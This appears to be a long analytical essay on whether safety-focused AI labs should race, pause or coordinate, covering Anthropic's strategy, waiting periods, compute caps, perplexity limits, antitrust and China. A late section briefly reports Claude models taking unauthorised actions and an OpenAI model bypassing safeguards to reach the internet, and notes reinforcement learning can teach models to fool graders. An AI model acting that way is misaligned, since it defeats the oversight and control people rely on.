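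The research can also speed up AI itself. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others published a method for training AI from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of what a system did and picks the better one. A separate model learns from many of these choices to predict what people prefer, and the system is then trained to get high scores from that model. The team taught a simulated figure to do backflips this way, and in their experiments people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

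Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to address the safety problem of conveying goals that are hard to write down. The method also turned out to be what language models needed to become useful assistants, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. For that reason, critics say it contributed to the AI race. But a method that makes models do what people want will nearly always make them easier to sell, so avoiding all such work would rule out much of alignment research.

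The same worry has returned with plans to automate alignment research, because an organisation can push the field forward without selling a model. Resolution, a well-funded organisation, is hiring for alignment research and plans to automate it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, fears that this plan will produce a lot of progress in capabilities.

### The race to the top

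Amodei relies most on the argument from influence. In his November essay, he writes that he hoped Anthropic could reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just its own. Other companies could adopt its published safety methods, its responsible practices would attract talented people and so push competitors to adopt similar practices, and its detailed public accounts of the risks would improve oversight. He calls this a race to the top. He insists that the aim is not to beat careless developers to powerful AI, so this argument differs from the two about finishing first.

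Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said so. He sees similar effects with customers and the press, and thinks people underestimate these effects because nobody coordinates them.

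The story is plausible, but Amodei does not say what X was or name any company that changed. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may mention X to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much X matters. Suppose 60 people choose Anthropic over a rival and 30 of them give X as their reason, but only five would have gone to the rival without it. The rival would think it had lost 30 recruits because of X. The exaggeration helps if X makes AI safer, but it would spread a useless practice just as well.

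A proper test would need records from the companies that lost the candidates. Researchers could compare how soon rivals adopted the safety practices that candidates mentioned with how soon they adopted similar practices that candidates didn't mention. If recruitment drives the change, rivals should adopt the mentioned practices sooner, and the companies that lost the most candidates should usually adopt them first. Researchers would also have to allow for new laws, which can push every company in the same direction, and check what the rivals actually did, since a company can publish a safety policy to please recruits without giving its safety team any power to delay a release.

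Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Over the years, Anthropic's statements have shifted towards favouring a position at the front. In a 2022 podcast quoted in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. In autumn 2026, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since said that this and some other recent statements could have been handled better.

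His footnote about companies that aren't leading fits the evidence that safety practices spread better. OpenAI had the best models when it followed Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy with one of its own. A lab probably has to be good enough to draw staff and customers from its rivals, but this case shows that it doesn't have to be first. If a careful lab can get most of the influence from second place while speeding up AI development less, it should prefer second place.

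### Influence over the law, and commercial interest

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published nine complaints about the company, and Amodei answered at length in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. The complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the end of Anthropic's commitment to stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

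Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He then listed choices that he says hurt the company far more than the actions on Calvin's list helped it. They include working on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular; adopting unusually strict safeguards against biological weapons; and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz doubts that any of these choices were cynical, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

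Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, is less generous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic will revise the proposals if they get in its way. He is particularly sceptical of outside evaluators who work in a company's offices. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them. Without that backing, he expects evaluators on a fraction of the staff's pay to apply for jobs at the company, and he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

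Karpf's weaker criticism is that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already included a proposal that governments require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November Amodei outlined a law and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. The conflict of interest is a more serious problem. A rule that helps Anthropic may still be a good rule, but Anthropic's support for it is little evidence of the company's motives. Choices that hurt the company and help its rivals are better evidence, such as refusing military work that OpenAI or Google can then take. Support for export controls on chips is weaker evidence because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

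### Has Anthropic made things better?

The harshest critics think this influence can't make up for the time the world has lost because of safety-minded researchers. Much of their case concerns the years before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-3 or on the scaling laws, which let every developer predict how much a bigger model would improve. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and argues that neither Google nor the Chinese companies committed very large sums until after ChatGPT. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

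That guess is probably too high for the technology itself. Other companies were clearly building larger language models too. Google had trained one with 11 billion parameters by late 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3. But GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and nobody else seems to have been ready to pay for a tenfold increase. OpenAI also released products that Google, with more to lose, might have held back for longer.

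Alexander, posting under his legal name, Siskind, has replied to a broader version of the charge, which blames the AI safety movement for inspiring the labs. He imagines a history without the movement in which AI arrives one to five years later, but nobody is discussing alignment, so nobody uses the extra years. At the earlier invented value of 0.3 points a month, that delay would be worth between 3.6 and 18 points. If months that early were worth only a tenth as much, the range would be 0.4 to 1.8. Most of this dispute is therefore about what people would have done with the time.

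Defenders of Anthropic also object that its critics don't consider what would have happened without it. OpenAI and Google would still have been at the frontier, and investors would have given much of the same money to them and to others. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but says that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. With only OpenAI and Google at the frontier, the field might have had weaker safety policies and less outside testing.

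Defenders sometimes also argue that a careful lab increases safety spending by a larger proportion than capabilities spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field spends $100 billion on capabilities and $1 billion on safety, and a new lab adds $10 billion and $1 billion. Capabilities spending rises by 10%, while safety spending doubles. But this calculation leaves out what rivals spend in response to the new lab, and the extra safety money helps only to the extent that safety research is short of money. If the important safety work has to happen in sequence, doubling the budget may save little time, while a 10% faster race leaves less time to do the work.

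The right comparison also depends on what Anthropic's founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have had more people arguing for caution, more of the best researchers on scaling, and one fewer rival. If they had gone into academia or policy, the field would have moved more slowly and done less safety research.

The answer may depend on the year. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, so the boom began with ChatGPT that November. In those years Anthropic added little to the pace and a good deal to the discussion of safety, and its effect was more likely good than bad. By 2026 it was leading some of the rankings, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It now has more influence over its rivals, but they also have much more to catch up to. We can't tell from the public evidence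 which effect is larger.

### Keeping authoritarian states from being first

Amodei's remaining argument is about countries. In September he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In November he wrote that stopping is undesirable partly because such states must be kept from building AI first.

This argument works much better for the United States than for any one company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese labs. Suppose American companies lead by four months and losing Anthropic would set them back by one. China would still be three months behind. Losing Anthropic could give China the lead only if the other American labs were much weaker than they are, or if they followed Anthropic's example and stopped too.

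Even for a country, the argument needs more steps than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and engineers matter too. China might also react dangerously if it saw the United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, we can't assume that the country that built it will still control it, which is Amodei's own fear. A government can also protect its lead by restricting chip exports, which slows the rival without speeding up anyone's AI.

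### The race against Germany

Altman's 2015 phrase recalls the most famous race to build a weapon before an authoritarian state could. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the physicists who pressed for an American or British bomb had good reason to be afraid, because they were refugees who knew the German scientists and respected their ability.

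They were wrong about how the race would go. In 1942 the German authorities judged that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept only a modest programme of reactor research, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project was then just starting to build its factories, and it came to employ more than 100,000 people. British intelligence suspected by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme, but the Americans wanted firmer proof. They got it that November, more than two years after Germany had dropped out of the race, when investigators following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

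Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work on the atomic bomb because he thought the only way to stop Hitler from using one was to be able to retaliate. Late in 1944 he learned at Los Alamos that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left that December. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that many colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

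Fear of Germany was a reasonable argument for starting the Manhattan Project, but the project had no rule for stopping when that reason disappeared, and new reasons to continue were easy to find. OpenAI's history is similar on a smaller scale. Its founders wanted to keep Google from winning, but the company did not slow down when ChatGPT put it ahead of Google. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A lab that races because of a particular rival could also say in advance what evidence about that rival would make it slow down.

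The comparison is not exact. AI companies can test one another's public models, so they know far more about their rivals than the Allies knew about Germany, though not about the models those rivals keep secret. Germany was also not the only other country that might build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from information its spies had taken from Los Alamos. Being first gave the United States four years as the only nuclear power, but its project also helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner.

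Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not visibly change when the bomb was finished. One physicist among thousands was easy to replace, and he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade anyone else to leave.

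## The case for a careful lab staying out or slowing down

A careful lab that leaves the race gives up its chance of building a safer system, but its exit may give the world more time and the remaining labs less reason to hurry. How much time depends on what happens to the lab's chips, staff, money and customers. Rivals that picked up all of them would hardly slow down.

### Where a departing lab's resources go

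The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Resource | Who could take it | How soon | What might be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The cloud companies that own them, then other labs | Weeks to months | Time spent adapting software |
| Staff | Any frontier lab | Days to hire, months to become productive | Working teams, and people who refuse to join a rival |
| Investment | Other labs, chipmakers or other industries | Months | Confidence, if the lab leaves out of fear |
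| Customers | Any lab with spare capacity | Hours to months | Pressure on the remaining labs to compete |

Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon, so the chips would still exist if it closed. Google could move its TPU chips to training Gemini very quickly, but a lab whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would first have to adapt it to TPUs. Computing power already moves between competitors. For example, xAI sells a large part of its own to Anthropic.

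Hiring is fast too. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, Microsoft offered all of them jobs within days. But people who move can't legally take their code and data with them, and an expert in one company's training system needs months to learn another's. Some of a careful lab's staff, probably including many of its safety researchers, would refuse to work for a less careful rival and go to a university, a government or a testing group instead. Rivals might therefore gain more of the lab's skill at making AI capable than of its skill at making AI safe.

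Investors can move money to the remaining labs quickly, but chip production takes longer to increase, so at first the extra money would mostly raise the price of chips. Anthropic's sales have already shown that companies will pay a lot for AI that writes software, and its rivals would keep selling it to them if Anthropic left. A lab that stayed out before anyone had proved this would have had a larger effect. But if a successful lab closed because it thought the technology was too dangerous, some investors might leave the industry too.

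Customers can switch quickly. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that the Pentagon cut its use of Claude during a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, and that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later. But serving new customers takes longer than signing them. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

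If customers move to a rival before it can get more chips, the rival has to turn them away or take chips from research. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a lab spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Suppose there are two such labs of equal size, and one closes, leaving its chips idle and sending all its customers to the other. The remaining lab needs 38% of its compute for customers, which leaves 45% for capabilities research if it cuts nothing else. Under the formula used earlier for software progress, it slows by about 15% until it gets more chips.

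We can also estimate the delay across the whole field. Suppose again that the departing lab has a quarter of the field's chips and staff, that transformative AI is 24 months away, and that all the remaining progress comes from software. If the chips and staff sit idle for three months and rivals then take over all of them, the delay is about three weeks. If a third of the staff never join a rival, the delay is 1.8 months.

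At 0.3 points a month, the value invented earlier, 1.8 months are worth about half a point. If the lab had a 25% chance of being first, it would do more good by leaving only if it was less than about 2 points safer than its replacement. This calculation leaves out the effect on competition, which could favour leaving, because in the race models removing a lab that is narrowly ahead makes the others safer.

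A lab that slows down without closing keeps its chips. It can use them to serve customers or do safety research, and no rival can use them to go faster. Slowing down may therefore delay the field more than leaving would, unless the lab's customers and investors lose patience.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The arguments so far have been about results. But many people think it is wrong to build something dangerous even if somebody else would build it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

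A utilitarian, who judges acts by how well things turn out for everyone, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. He argued that George would lose his integrity if he had to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans changed which act had the best outcome.

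Jonathan Glover took results more seriously than Williams did, but he also thought people used this excuse too freely. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he separated the claim that someone else would do the same thing from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered the second claim with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit could say he harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts. By the same reasoning, a lab can't dismiss its effect on the date just because it is only a few days.

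The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is harder to answer. If someone else would certainly do it, just as quickly and no better or worse, refusing has no direct effect. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project came close to this case. But Glover pointed out that refusing also has side effects, such as the example it sets, which people who say "someone else will" tend to forget.

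The case of George also supports frontier labs less than it seems to. George does some good by taking the job because he would do it slowly. A lab that followed his example would join the race but work slowly. A lab that works as fast as its rivals has to argue instead that its product will be safer.

Labs are also less sure than George was that someone else would do the work in their place. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival takes over a lab's work at once, and a 10% chance that nobody does it for a year. The lab's withdrawal would then delay the work by 1.2 months on average, even though it would probably make no difference. People who predict that someone else will do the work also usually have a reason to want that to be true.

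The excuse that other labs would continue anyway also depends on what those labs decide, and they may be using the same excuse. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each continue because the other two would, each could be right that stopping alone would change little, but together they might still produce a race that none of them wanted. Every time a lab uses the argument in public, it gives its rivals evidence that it won't stop.

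Even a correct forecast doesn't remove responsibility. A driver who hits a pedestrian is still to blame even if the drunk driver behind would have hit the pedestrian anyway. Glover discussed a strict version of this idea, which he named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that falsehood may rule the world, but not through me. He objected that someone who followed it without exception would let a disaster happen to avoid a small wrong. A lab that held back on principle while a reckless competitor finished first might be open to the same criticism. But a lab knows much more about what it is building than about what its replacement would have built, which is a good reason to give its own acts some extra weight.

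### What happened when labs held back

Google had a conversational model called Meena by 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, by 2021, but released neither as a public chatbot. Google worried about false and offensive answers, and it had a profitable search engine to protect. Two of the researchers behind these models, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release them and left in 2021 to found a chatbot company.

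OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google later brought Shazeer back in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. Google's caution may have kept chatbots from the public for a year or more, but the company also lost valuable staff because of it and then abandoned it in a hurry.

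Anthropic kept its first Claude for research in 2022 and released a version in March 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded. Its restraint gained the world about half a year at most. It may have gained less, because Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up a rival even while holding its own model back, because restraint can't reassure rivals who don't know about it.

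In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely so that they could find and repair security flaws before attackers used similar models to exploit them. OpenAI caught up within months, but defenders had some time to prepare. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first. Such limits reduce misuse by outsiders, but they don't slow development much, since the lab can still use the model for its own research.

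Some of the restraint in 2026 did affect development. After Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned its pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

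Neither company stopped developing AI, and both were still among the leaders in December. This is weak evidence that a lab can pause briefly and stay among the leaders. We can infer little from it about a long pause by one lab, because the two companies held back at about the same time.

### How much Anthropic's commitments delay

A lab slows down unilaterally if it does so whatever its rivals do. It slows down conditionally if its decision depends on a condition, such as rivals slowing down too or a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. Several labs coordinate a slowdown if they follow a common agreement or law. These types can overlap, since labs could agree on a limit that applies only until monitoring improves.

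In November Anthropic unilaterally committed to two delays. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this waiting period as an experiment. Amodei wants a law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

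The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waiting periods would delay two milestones. Lifland gives these medians, with wide uncertainty around them:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

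The six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days because other research continues. Lifland's group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

A waiting period also leaves researchers with the models they already have, which are only slightly worse. If AI's help doubles the speed of research every six months, a lab that always used 60-day-old models would work at about 80% of the speed it could otherwise reach. With a 14-day wait, it would work at about 95%. The loss is small at any moment but continues for as long as the wait applies. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

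These delays also depend on who takes part. The 60-to-90-day estimate is for a proposed law that would apply to all the American frontier labs. The 14-day and pretraining-delay estimates start from decisions by Anthropic alone. If Anthropic would otherwise be first and the other labs don't wait, transformative AI is delayed only until a rival builds it. If Anthropic's lead has a median of one month and follows the same pattern as in the earlier calculations, losing four weeks would delay transformative AI by about three weeks on average and give a rival a 47% chance of finishing first. If Anthropic were already behind, slowing down would have almost no direct effect on when transformative AI arrives.

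Lifland's group also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. If a rule covered only major new models, a lab could avoid the wait by making many small improvements and using each one immediately.

### Limits that several labs would share

One alternative is to limit how much compute labs use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, would do far more than either waiting period. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It describes combining the two as ideal, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period does more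 later on.

Neither would work if labs could cheat. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a lab could break almost any such rule on unmonitored computers. The paper proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. The company would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of computing used for each, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

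People would argue over which work counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Training models on human preferences would therefore count against the cap, although researchers developed it partly for safety.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different limit on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that labs should compare models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, after pretraining, about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's private test, which uses computer code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural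 logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.0.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning models write down. Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. But Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) noted.

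One problem is that companies divide text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses more fragments per word, which makes its perplexity look lower. Suppose two labs' models predict text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. A lab that averages 1.2 fragments per word would have a loss of 1.0 per fragment, while one that averages 1.5 would have a loss of 0.8 and seem much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this, but a neutral body would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

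Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how high they are. Labs could also shift their scores by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a lab unable to improve pretraining any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan warns that this could be more dangerous. The worry is reasonable because reinforcement learning can teach models to fool whoever grades them.

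Kaplan would rather combine several measures. As oaoage describes the plan, these would cover a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic intends to share such data with OpenAI and others. A combination of measures would be harder to cheat than a single number, but companies would have more to argue about. A model might exceed the limit on one measure while staying well below the limits on the others, and companies would have to decide beforehand whether that meant stopping.

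In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get all the frontier developers to agree.

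### Competition law

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and agreeing to produce less is a classic violation. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was harmful.

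A safety agreement between labs might fare better if it only set technical standards. A joint limit on their products' capabilities would be much riskier. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The US government can reduce the antitrust risk to AI companies that agree to slow down. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can also sponsor voluntary agreements and give the companies that join them a defence against antitrust claims, as they did in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also impose a limit itself, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

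A lab can adopt a limit by itself without breaking these rules, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as something each lab could do alone. But if every lab waited for private assurances from the others, a court might treat the result as an agreement.

### The dispute over China

If a limit binds only American labs, China might overtake them. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but he thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also supports tighter chip controls. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with him on both points.

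The size of that advantage depends on how we measure it. American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in computing power is more important. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally good. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's pace with 29% of its compute and use the rest for customers and safety.

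China might combine its chips in one national project while the American labs stayed separate. If four American labs shared the country's chips equally, each would still have 2.25 times as many as the Chinese project. On Parrack's figures, each lab's research would be about 1.5 times as fast as the project's. The argument depends more on export controls, since the American advantage would shrink if China could buy or make enough chips.

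Parrack adds that careful pacing might not slow a lab much, because safety failures have already set OpenAI back weeks or months through pauses and a cancelled release. But a lab gains from this only if its slower pace prevents such failures.

How much of their lead American labs would lose by slowing down also depends on how Chinese labs make progress. Suppose American labs are four months ahead and work at half speed for six months. If Chinese labs rely on their own research, the lead falls to one month. If they mainly copy American models, they slow down too, and the lead hardly changes. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would leave Chinese companies with worse models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. Chinese labs both copy and do their own research, so American labs would probably lose between zero and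 three months of their lead.

Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

The lead in chips that Parrack describes may be enough to allow a delay of one year. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, and the United States could delay that long only if export controls held throughout or it made a deal with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.
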